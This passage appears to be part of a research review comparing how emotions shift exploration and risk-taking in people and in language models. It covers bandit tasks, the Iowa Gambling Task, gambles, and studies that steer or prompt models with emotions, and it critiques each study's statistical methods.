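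People with more somatic anxiety, a tendency to physical symptoms such as sweating and trembling, explored less. They were less drawn to the more uncertain machine. In the first experiment, the average w2 was 0.137, and w2 was lower by 0.070 for each standard deviation of somatic anxiety. They also chose the better-looking machine more consistently, with w1 higher by 0.217 for each standard deviation. Both effects appeared again in the second experiment, where w2 was lower by 0.050 and w1 was higher by 0.194.

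The effect on directed exploration was barely significant in both experiments (p of about 0.03), and Fan and colleagues did not correct for testing twelve such relationships in each. Finding the effect twice makes chance a less likely explanation. In the second experiment, they also asked people to predict payoffs and rate their confidence. The ratings of people with more somatic anxiety reflected differences in uncertainty less well, which may be why they took less interest in the uncertain machine. Worry had no reliable effect, and a general tendency toward unpleasant feelings increased directed exploration only in the first experiment.

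These are differences between people, so they do not show what happens when someone becomes anxious. Li, Lavalley and colleagues (2024), in *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders*, induced anxiety by making it harder for 119 people to breathe in through a mask while they played. In the 61 people with depression or an anxiety disorder, directed exploration fell from 5.69 to 4.89 on the researchers' measure. It did not change in the 58 healthy people, and random exploration did not change significantly in either group. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.048).

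Other studies conflict on whether anxious people explore more or less. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* covers six studies of anxiety, of which three found more exploration and three found less, depending on the type of game. *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* found that people with more somatic anxiety tended to have less desire for free information, which suggests that cost matters. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* found no link between measures of exploration strategy and psychiatric questionnaires. The human evidence therefore doesn't support a firm prediction about what an anxious language model would do.

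### Mood in the Iowa Gambling Task

The card game that Ho and colleagues gave to language models is the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced in 1994 to study poor decisions in people with damage to part of the frontal lobes. Players must learn by experience which two decks lose money in the long run. Researchers usually divide the 100 cards into five blocks of 20 and score each block as the number of cards from good decks minus the number from bad ones.

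*In the winning mood* (De Vries, Holland and Witteman, 2008) predicts that mood will matter most in the second block. By then players have had their first big losses and have a hunch about which decks are bad, but cannot yet explain it. If happy people trust their feelings more, they should act on the hunch sooner. In the first of three studies, which had 53 students, happier students did better in the second block, and mood was not significantly related to the score in any other block.

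In the next two studies, students watched a clip from *The Muppet Show* to induce a happy mood or *Schindler's List* to induce a sad one. In the first of these, happy students took about 13 of the 20 cards in the second block from good decks, and sad students took about 11. In the other, which used 32 new students and a computerised version of the game, happy students took about 12 and sad students about 9. But sad students did better in the final block of that study, taking about 16 good cards against 13. De Vries and colleagues suggest that sad players rely on explicit knowledge, which they have by the end of the game. When they combined all three studies, mood was significantly related to card choices only in the second block.

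A score in this game does not measure exploration directly, because a happy player could get more good cards by learning faster or by ending the search sooner. The studies also had no neutral group, like the first student-fees experiment.

Later work has not settled the direction of the effect. In a preregistered experiment, *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning* found that people in a negative mood drew an estimated 4.8 fewer cards from the winning decks over the last 60 rounds than people in a neutral mood, but the interval ran from 9.7 fewer to roughly no difference. *Seeing the forest through the trees* cites several studies in which a negative mood improved people's choices.

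### Anxious text and GPT-3.5

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, tested whether anxious text changes how a language model explores. In the first version of the paper, from April 2023, they had GPT-3.5 describe something that made it feel anxious, something that made it feel happy, or something it knew, and put the description before a two-armed bandit task. The model played 200 ten-turn games after each of nine such prompts.

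They then compared the probit weights after happy text with those after anxious text:

| Weight | Happy text minus anxious text |
|---|---|
| Exploitation (w1) | 0.69 |
| Directed exploration (w2) | −0.11 |
| Random exploration (w3) | −0.99 |

Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that anxious text made the model exploit less and explore more, and therefore earn less than it did after happy text.

However, w1 and w3 both affect how closely choices follow the payoffs, and their changes here have opposite effects. If the regression used V and TU as defined above, happy text changed the effect of V by 0.69 − 0.99/TU, which is positive when TU is above about 1.4 and negative below that. Anxious text would then have made the model follow the payoffs less closely when it was very unsure about the machines, and more closely when it knew them well. The coefficients therefore do not show that anxious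 text made the model more erratic at every level of uncertainty.

The comparison with neutral text should show whether the difference came from the anxious text or the happy text, but the reported result is inconsistent. The paper describes the difference in rewards between anxious and neutral text as not significant but gives a p-value of 0.003, well below the usual threshold of 0.05, so either the description or the number is wrong.

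The experiment also ran 1,800 games but used only nine texts. With that many games, even a small difference between prompts will be statistically reliable, but it may come from peculiarities of the texts and not from anxiety.

GPT-3.5 explored more, whereas Fan and colleagues found that people with somatic anxiety explored less. A model that accurately imitated those people would also have explored less, but GPT-3.5 could still have been imitating the popular idea of an anxious person as indecisive.

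The same paper reports a test of social bias. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, then asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The description does not contain the answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. The researchers counted choosing either person as a biased answer, so the score measures how often a model guesses, whether or not the guess follows a stereotype.

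In the first version, GPT-3.5 gave the fewest biased answers after neutral text. To check that anxious text had not made the model worse at everything, the researchers selected questions it answered correctly when the description contained the answer. Anxious text still led to more biased answers on the ambiguous versions of those questions.

A later version of the paper tells a different story. It starts with twelve models and keeps the six that answered an anxiety questionnaire consistently when the researchers reworded the questions or reordered the answers. Its results do not include the bandit task. On the bias test, the researchers now compared each kind of text with no added text at all. The figures are changes in the log-odds of a biased answer:

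| Version | Compared with | Anxious text | Happy text | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, GPT-3.5 | Neutral text | 0.35 | 0.12 | |
| Later, six models | No added text | 0.62 | | 0.71 |

In the later version, neutral text raised bias about as much as anxious text did. If the study had compared anxious text only with an empty prompt, as Ho and colleagues did with anger, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of anxiety.

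The anxious texts may still have had a small effect of their own, because these coefficients hold a model's questionnaire score constant, and a higher score went with slightly more bias, by 0.08 in log-odds per unit. The questionnaire's scale runs from 1 to 4, so if the scores were in raw units, going from the lowest score to the highest would add 0.24, about a third of the effect of neutral text. The relationship did not appear in GPT-4 or Claude-1. GPT-4 had accidentally been trained on the bias test, and the researchers suspected that Claude-1 had been too.

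The neutral text may also have affected the model's answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that asking a model about something it knows may prepare it for questions that test knowledge. It may also encourage the model to give an answer when it should say that nobody can tell.

### Anger and early commitment

Ho and colleagues tested exploration on a larger scale. They first checked whether the model-written scenes expressed the intended emotions. Models identified the intended emotion in 96 per cent of the scenes, and three people who classified 80 scenes averaged 95 per cent accuracy. But raters were explicitly instructed to identify the emotion in the text rather than their own, so these checks do not show that reading the scenes put a model into an emotional state.

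The main experiment used GPT-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, each in three agent designs. The Query agent saw a list of past choices and results before each turn. The ReAct agent wrote brief reasoning before each choice. The Reflexion agent kept a short written strategy and revised it during the game. Its learning curve was the closest to a human one. Each combination of model and design played 18 games with an angry scene and 18 without, and the researchers matched the games on deck order and payoffs.

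For each of the twelve combinations, the study compared anger with no scene on four measures: the score for each of the first two blocks, the combined score and the profit. Two of these 48 tests were significant at the 0.05 level. Chance alone would produce about 2.4, so the study found no average effect of anger on how well the agents played. Both significant results came from Qwen3-4B as a ReAct agent, which played worse under anger.

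The study by Ho and colleagues was not always sensitive enough to find an effect of the size seen in people. In the second block, the happy and sad students in de Vries and colleagues' study differed by about 5 points. For Reflexion agents, the design that learned most like people, the smallest difference that Ho and colleagues could reliably detect in a block was 6 to 8 points, so they could easily have missed a 5-point effect. For the other two designs, it was between 1 and 5 points. However, the lowest of these figures came from Qwen2.5-7B as a ReAct agent, which without a scene took exactly as many good cards as bad ones in every game and may have been cycling through the decks without learning anything.

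Anger had larger effects on how the agents searched, which Ho and colleagues measured by counting the different decks an agent tried in its first ten rounds. For Query agents, anger reduced this number by 0.85 standard deviations in Qwen3-4B and 0.87 in Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it by 0.33 in GPT-oss-20b and 0.56 in Llama. In the other two designs, the effects were smaller and mostly negative.

Another measure was lock-in, the round at which an agent first began a run of three identical choices. Anger made the Qwen2.5-7B Query agent lock in about 11 rounds earlier (p = 0.0003) but the GPT-oss-20b Query agent lock in 0.85 standard deviations later.

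Exploration and lock-in add 24 comparisons to the 48, and the paper reports more. The Qwen2.5-7B agent's early lock-in would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, since even 100 comparisons would raise its p-value only to 0.03. Adding the scene to that agent's prompt therefore probably did cause the early lock-in, but the anger in the scene may not have, because there was no neutral scene for comparison. A general effect of anger should also not reverse when the same experiment is run on a different model.

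The paper's closest equivalent to the probit model is a formula for the chance of choosing a deck, with one weight for the deck's average result so far and another for how rarely the agent has tried it. Ho and colleagues fitted it to GPT-oss-20b as a Reflexion agent. Under anger, the weight on results was lower in rounds 21 to 30, and the weight on unfamiliar decks was higher in rounds 20 to 40. This suggests less exploitation and more directed exploration under anger, whereas the Qwen Query agents explored less.

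### Labels that change exploration

A language model's exploration can change even when no emotional text precedes the game. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a bandit with three options, which had fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the names of the options. Some names were meaningless codes such as "f4tjo5", some were ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", and some were emotional words such as "Phenomenal" and "Repulsive". They gave the flattering name to the best option in some games and to the worst in others.

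The researchers measured regret, which here is 0 for a player who always chooses the best option and 1 for a player who always chooses the worst. The table gives average regret in the plainest version of the game:

| Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless codes | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, "Highest" on the best option | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Ranks, "Highest" on the worst option | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
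| Emotional words, positive on the best option | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Emotional words, positive on the worst option | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

A standard algorithm that uses only the numbers scored 0.15. With meaningful names, Qwen3 and OLMo tended to choose the option with the most promising name and stay with it. This saved time when the name was accurate and hurt their results when it was not. Gemini was much less affected, although it too relied on names when it had to recommend clothes from a description of the user. Each condition had only ten games, so small differences are unreliable, but a rise from 0.00 to 0.79 is too large to attribute to chance.

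The models used the options' names as category cues instead of searching for evidence. This is closer to heuristic processing than to the influence of incidental affect, because the names carried information about the options. Emotion isn't needed to explain this behavior. A researcher who put an emotional story before a bandit task with options called "safe" and "risky" would have to show that the story had not merely changed what those names suggested to the model.

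Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every payoff, so that the options paid −25, −50 and −75. The models then explored much more and relied less on the names, even though the differences between options stayed the same. In a further test, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its payoff from −2 to 2. Qwen3 and OLMo became much more likely to switch as soon as the payoff was negative. The models seem to act as if rewards are normally positive and a negative one is a reason to try another option.

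Anxious text could therefore increase exploration through its content alone. If the text made every payoff seem slightly worse, a small gain might look like a loss and prompt the model to switch, even though it compared the options exactly as before. Researchers could test this with payoffs far above zero, such as 50 and 75, which would still seem clearly positive if the text made them look slightly worse. If anxious text still increased exploration more than neutral text did, it would be affecting how the model searches.

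## Risk-taking in people and in language models

Gambles are a convenient way to study mood because an experimenter can state the odds and payoffs exactly, vary them separately and see how the choice changes. But a mood can change how often someone gambles in several ways, and only some of them are changes in processing style.

### Odds, values and sensitivity

Suppose someone can take $40 for certain or a gamble that pays $100 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays $50 on average. A frightened person might turn it down because winning seems less likely than it is. They might judge the odds correctly but prefer the certain $40 to the chance of more. Or they might pay so little attention to the numbers that they choose almost at random.

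Tak and colleagues used a version of the logistic rule that separates these possibilities:

P = σ(τ[w(p)·G^ρ − S^ρ] + b), where w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

P is the probability of gambling, p is the stated chance of winning, G is the prize and S is the sure payment. The function w(p) is the weight the chooser gives to the chance p. When α, β and ρ are all 1, the part in square brackets is the difference in expected value, or average winnings. In the example, with τ = 0.2 and b = 0, the person gambles with probability 0.88. The table shows the effect of changing one parameter.

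| Parameter | What it describes | Example | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | How likely winning seems overall | At β = 1.5, a 50 per cent chance counts as 35 | Content |
| ρ | How much more a large sum is worth than a small one | At ρ = 0.7, the sure $40 is worth slightly more than the gamble | Content |
| b | A general liking or dislike of gambling | At b = −3, P falls to 0.27 | Content |
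| τ | How strongly the difference in value affects the choice | At τ = 0.02, P falls to 0.55 | Processing |
| α | How much the weight changes when the stated chance changes | At α = 0.5, chances of 10 and 90 per cent count as 22 and 72 | Processing |

A change in β, ρ or b moves the point at which a gamble becomes attractive. A fall in τ or α reduces evidence sensitivity, meaning that the person responds less to the numbers. A lower ρ also makes someone respond less to large prizes, but it describes what the money is worth to them, not how closely they consider it. Loss aversion, λ, is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain, so it also describes what the money is worth to them.

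### Happiness, fear and anger in people

Happy people don't always bet more, as they would be expected to if a good mood simply brought pleasant outcomes to mind. In 1983, Alice Isen and Robert Patrick found that people who had just received a small gift bet more than others when they were likely to win, but less on a long shot. In later work by Isen and Thomas Nygren, happy people rated their chances of winning higher than others did, yet were less willing to gamble when they could lose a lot. Happiness seems to have raised people's estimates of their chances and also made losses matter more to them, perhaps because a loss would spoil the mood. Both are changes in content, and they have opposite effects on betting, so an experiment that only counts accepted gambles could miss both.

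Lerner and Keltner had earlier found that people prone to fear tended to be pessimistic and people prone to anger optimistic. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they found the same pattern when they induced the emotions. They also found it in choices, where fearful people preferred safe options and angry people preferred risky ones. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's, as the appraisal-tendency account predicts.

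Later tests support this only in part. Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated three of the original experiments with 780 people in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. They confirmed the predictions for optimism in general and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for every measure. A review of the replication by Peer Community in Registered Reports is titled "Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework".

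A content effect can look like better processing. People usually gamble more when an experimenter describes the same outcomes as losses than as gains. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, people who had just seen photographs of angry faces no longer showed this framing effect. The effect disappeared because anger made them gamble more when the wording mentioned gains, which raised that rate to the rate for losses, and not because they ignored the irrelevant wording. Fearful faces made people gamble less when the wording mentioned gains, so the framing effect grew.

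### How large the effects are

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) pooled 136 effects from 9,544 people. Each effect is a correlation, r, which is positive when fear goes with less risk-taking or higher estimates of risk. The average was 0.22 overall, 0.15 in experiments that induced fear (equivalent to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between two groups), and 0.33 in comparisons with clinically anxious people.

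Individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84. Wake and colleagues report a heterogeneity statistic of Q = 1,210.8, where chance alone would give about 135, so nearly 90 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between studies. Few study features explained these differences. Among studies of choices, the average effect was 0.31 when people could win something tangible and 0.14 when they could not. Stronger fear did not produce larger effects.

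Fear raised people's estimates of how likely bad outcomes were (0.17) about as much as their estimates of how bad those outcomes would be (0.18). Both are content effects. The pooled effects measure how much risk people took or perceived, so they do not show whether fear also makes people's choices less sensitive to expected value.

If anger and fear have opposite effects on risk-taking, fearful people should differ more from angry people than from people in a neutral state. Wake and colleagues found the reverse, with an average difference of 0.13 from angry people and 0.25 from people in a neutral state. However, the gap between these averages was not statistically significant, and only 15 effects used an angry group.

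In *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making* (2022), a meta-analysis of 28 experiments, Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers concluded that emotions of the same valence affect risky choices differently. Unlike Wake and colleagues, they found that financial consequences did not change the effect, but they suggest that the samples were too small to reveal a difference. In *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023), Marini found 114 effects to pool across happiness, sadness, fear and anger, or fewer than 30 per emotion on average.

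The largest recent experiment, *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), was a preregistered study of 7,000 people, most of whom watched film clips and then made choices that affected their pay. The clips strongly changed the intended emotions, but risk-taking did not differ between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, or between any emotion and no clip. If the seven groups were of equal size, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, less than half the average for induced fear in Wake and colleagues' meta-analysis. The use of film clips may partly explain the result, because the few studies in that meta-analysis that induced fear by video found an average effect of only 0.08.

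Studies of general mood have found opposite effects. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano found that people took more risk the better they felt. *Chasing emotional losses* reports that people took more risk when they felt worse, perhaps in the hope that a large win would cheer them up. Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found that emotions from an unrelated event affected only men's choices, and affected them more when the odds were unknown. Overall, the human evidence supports a small average effect of fear that varies greatly with circumstances, and is less clear about other emotions.

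### Emotional prompts and gambling

In an early test on a language model, reported in *Risk and prosocial behavioural cues elicit human-like response patterns from AI chatbots*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) described positive, negative or neutral scenarios to ChatGPT and then asked it about investments. GPT-4's answers varied with the scenario more than GPT-3.5's did. This may be because a more capable model is better at working out how an emotional person would invest. The researchers did not take the results as evidence that the models had emotions. Because the study compared positive with negative scenarios, it could not test whether fear and anger have different effects.

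Tak and colleagues compared specific emotions by prompting and steering Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. The model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30 to 70 per cent chance of winning. Each gamble's expected value was within 15 per cent of the sure sum.

Without emotional manipulation, the model almost always chose whichever option was worth more, and its estimated ρ was close to 1. It took the stated odds nearly at face value. When prompted with fear, the model almost never gambled, while prompted anger made it gamble even when the sure sum was worth more. Steering towards fear made the model gamble less at each level of expected value, but it still gambled more as the offers improved.

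The fitted weights for probabilities followed a similar pattern. Under prompted fear, even a high chance of winning had little weight. Steered fear lowered the weight of small and moderate chances but barely changed the weight of high ones. Both methods also lowered ρ, so extra money counted for less.

Steered fear looks mainly like a change in content, because the model became more reluctant to gamble but its choices still depended on the numbers. Thinking mode had a clearer effect on processing. When Tak and colleagues tested models without it, the probability of gambling often barely changed with expected value. Turning it on made that probability rise steeply, as expected, near the point where the two options had equal expected value.

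### Whether prompted fear reduces sensitivity

Gambling rates near 0 per cent are weak evidence about sensitivity, and the problem is severe here because the best gamble was worth only 15 per cent more than the sure sum. A chooser who valued every gamble at 13 per cent below its average winnings would turn down nearly all of them, even if they weighed each offer perfectly. Ordinary risk aversion would be enough to explain some refusals. With ρ = 0.88, a standard estimate for people, the best offer with a 30 per cent chance of winning is slightly worse than the sure sum.

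The near absence of gambling under prompted fear is therefore consistent with pessimism about the odds, a strong dislike of gambling, or a rule such as "frightened people never gamble" that ignores the offers. Only the rule would be a loss of sensitivity to the offers. Better offers, such as gambles worth two, five or twenty times the sure sum, would distinguish these explanations. The fitted weights and ρ can't distinguish them, because if a model rejects every gamble, we learn only that it values the gambles below a certain level.

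Prompted anger looks like better evidence of lost sensitivity, because the model accepted some gambles and the fitted curve became flatter. But the curve could also flatten if the model consistently overvalued gambles, because it plots choices against the difference in dollars and assumes that α, β and ρ are all 1. If anger made every gamble seem 10 per cent better than it is, the model would accept a gamble worth $92.50 over a sure $100 but reject one worth $8.50 over a sure $10. Both choices follow the same rule, but they would seem erratic because the model accepted an average loss of $7.50 and refused one of $1.50. Fitting all the parameters together would show whether τ had fallen.

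### Gambles with losses

Tak and colleagues also offered coin flips that could win or lose between $5 and $14, with the alternative of doing nothing. They described acceptance with a logistic rule and found the gain G at which the model would accept a loss L half the time:

G = (−β₀ − β_L·L)/β_G

Here β_G and β_L are the effects of the gain and the loss on acceptance, and β₀ is the general tendency to accept. The slope of this line, −β_L/β_G, is λ. Without emotional manipulation, Qwen3 had a λ of about 1, so it weighted losses and gains about equally. Steered fear raised the whole line, so the model required some extra gain before accepting any loss. Tak and colleagues call this an "entry fee" and consider it consistent with greater sensitivity to losses. But it is closer to a general reluctance to gamble, because greater loss aversion would make the line steeper, and the extra gain required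 would grow with the size of the loss.

The model rejected every coin flip under prompted fear. The most favourable one offered a $14 gain against a $5 loss, so if the model had no general dislike of gambling, rejecting them all shows only that its loss aversion (λ) was above 2.8. Marks and Vollberg cite 2.25 as the standard human estimate. A person with that value would accept only 4 of the 100 combinations of gain and loss, so the test could not measure even a modest increase in an ordinary person's loss aversion.

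Newer models resemble the unmanipulated Qwen3. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave models a choice between sure sums and even-odds gambles, without inducing any emotion. The table shows how often they gambled:

| Model | When the gamble was worth more | When it was worth less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 | 94–100% | 0–10% |
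| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 23% |

When the two options were worth the same, most models preferred the sure sum. Estimates of λ ran from 0.88 to 1.59. To see how an emotion affects the models that follow expected value most closely, an experimenter should therefore include many nearly equal offers, where a small bias can change the choice, and a few very unequal ones to measure sensitivity.

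Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel. Most models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people in a similar study had rated them about equally. This imbalance was largely absent from the models' choices, and the ratings did not reliably explain those choices better than the amounts of money did, so a model's report of how an outcome would feel is weak evidence about how it will gamble. When two of the models rated many outcomes together instead of one at a time, their ratings became almost proportional to the money.

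### Fear in a model that inspects buildings

A test outside gambling separates caution from sensitivity more clearly. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, to judge from photographs which of 65 buildings were unsafe after earthquakes. Zhou steered the model with a fear vector derived from photographs of emotional scenes, excluding images of rubble, disasters and similar subjects.

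Zhou used signal detection theory, which describes judgments with two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe buildings the model calls unsafe, F is the share of safe buildings it calls unsafe, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones, so a change in d′ is a change in evidence sensitivity. A higher c means it needs more evidence before it calls a building unsafe.

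| Steering | Unsafe buildings called unsafe (of 37) | Others called unsafe (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Steering the model toward fear made it much more likely to call a building unsafe, but no better at telling which buildings were unsafe. Zhou describes the effect as a shift in the criterion, c. The fall in d′ is not good evidence that fear harmed judgment, because the random vector lowered d′ slightly more. The fall also depends heavily on the unsteered model having made no false alarms. With one false alarm, the unsteered model's d′ would have been 1.03, the same as under fear.

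Steering the model only while it described the photographs produced 94 per cent of the effect. Fear therefore worked mostly by changing how the model described the damage, much as a mood can change which details come to mind. A happiness vector had no significant effect, but Zhou could not run the same test for sadness, because every sadness vector strong enough to have an effect made the model label almost every scene sad. The result does not show whether fear differs from other unpleasant emotions. Priming is also a simple explanation, since a threat vector may make "unsafe" a more likely answer to any question.

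### What everyone knows about fear

Opposite effects of fear and anger on risk-taking rule out one kind of priming, in which the prompts or vectors only activate unpleasant ideas in general. But as with anger and worry, they do little to rule out imitation, because it is common knowledge that fearful people avoid risk and angry people are reckless.

The size of the effect also suggests this explanation for the prompting result. Induced fear changes people's risk-taking by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, and sometimes not at all, yet prompted fear almost stopped Qwen3 from gambling. A model that reproduced how frightened people actually behave should show a small, unreliable effect, while one that followed the popular belief about how they behave could show a large one.

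Steering with fear had smaller and more graded effects, but these could still come from a link between the concepts of fear and danger. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) steered without inducing any emotion, using a direction derived from the contrast between words such as "gamble", "hazard" and "peril" and words such as "safety", "guarantee" and "refuge". As a control, an experimenter could remove this direction from a fear vector, as described earlier for sadness and caution, and see whether the remainder still reduced gambling.

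### Effects that few people would guess

Most people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues cite research in which sadness reduced it. Few people would predict this, since a sad person might seem likely to assume the worst about the unknown. Tak and colleagues offered models a prize for drawing a red ball and let them choose between an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and one whose mixture was not stated.

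Qwen3-4B strongly preferred the known urn. Prompted sadness made this preference slightly stronger, the opposite of the human result. Steered sadness weakened it, as in people, and weakened it most when the prize was large. The prompted model's answers are in effect its prediction of how a sad person would choose, and that prediction was wrong. The study's most suggestive result is that steering still shifted the model's choices in the human direction, so the steered model was probably not acting out its prediction of sad people's behavior.

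However, steering may have made the models' choices more random. The unsteered models chose the known urn nearly every time, so there was little room for the preference to grow. Any added randomness would move their choices towards 50 per cent, the same rate expected from a chooser indifferent to ambiguity. One unsteered Olmo model with no thinking mode seemed indifferent, but Tak and colleagues found that it was mostly following the order in which the urns appeared. The study did not use a random vector as a control, so it could not rule out added randomness as the cause. The effect of sadness on Qwen3-8B was also erratic.

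Another surprising human effect gives a reason for doubt. Tak and colleagues cite a study in which sadness lowered the price people asked for something they owned and raised the price they would pay for it, while disgust lowered both. They asked Qwen3-4B to price everyday objects such as mugs and notebooks. The average prices, in dollars, were:

| Manipulation | Selling price | Buying price |
|---|---|---|
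| None | 5.17 | 7.89 |
| Prompted sadness | 4.45 | 7.44 |
| Steered sadness | 5.21 | 9.95 |
| Prompted disgust | 3.18 | 4.82 |
| Steered disgust | 4.12 | 10.14 |

Steering the model toward sadness raised its buying price, as sadness does in people, but prompting it with sadness did not. Steering toward disgust raised the buying price by about as much, although disgust lowers it in people. Steering may therefore raise buying prices whatever the emotion, and the match for sadness could be a coincidence. Prompting with disgust lowered both buying and selling prices, as disgust does in people. The unmanipulated model's selling price was also lower than its buying price, the reverse of the usual human pattern, so Tak and colleagues give little weight to the effects of emotion on these prices.

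Researchers could test whether a chooser has become indifferent to ambiguity or is answering at random by replacing the known urn with one that holds only 5 red balls out of 50. An indifferent chooser would nearly always take the unknown urn, while a random one would still take each urn about half the time. Researchers could then steer with a random vector and with other unpleasant emotions to check whether the effect is specific to sadness.
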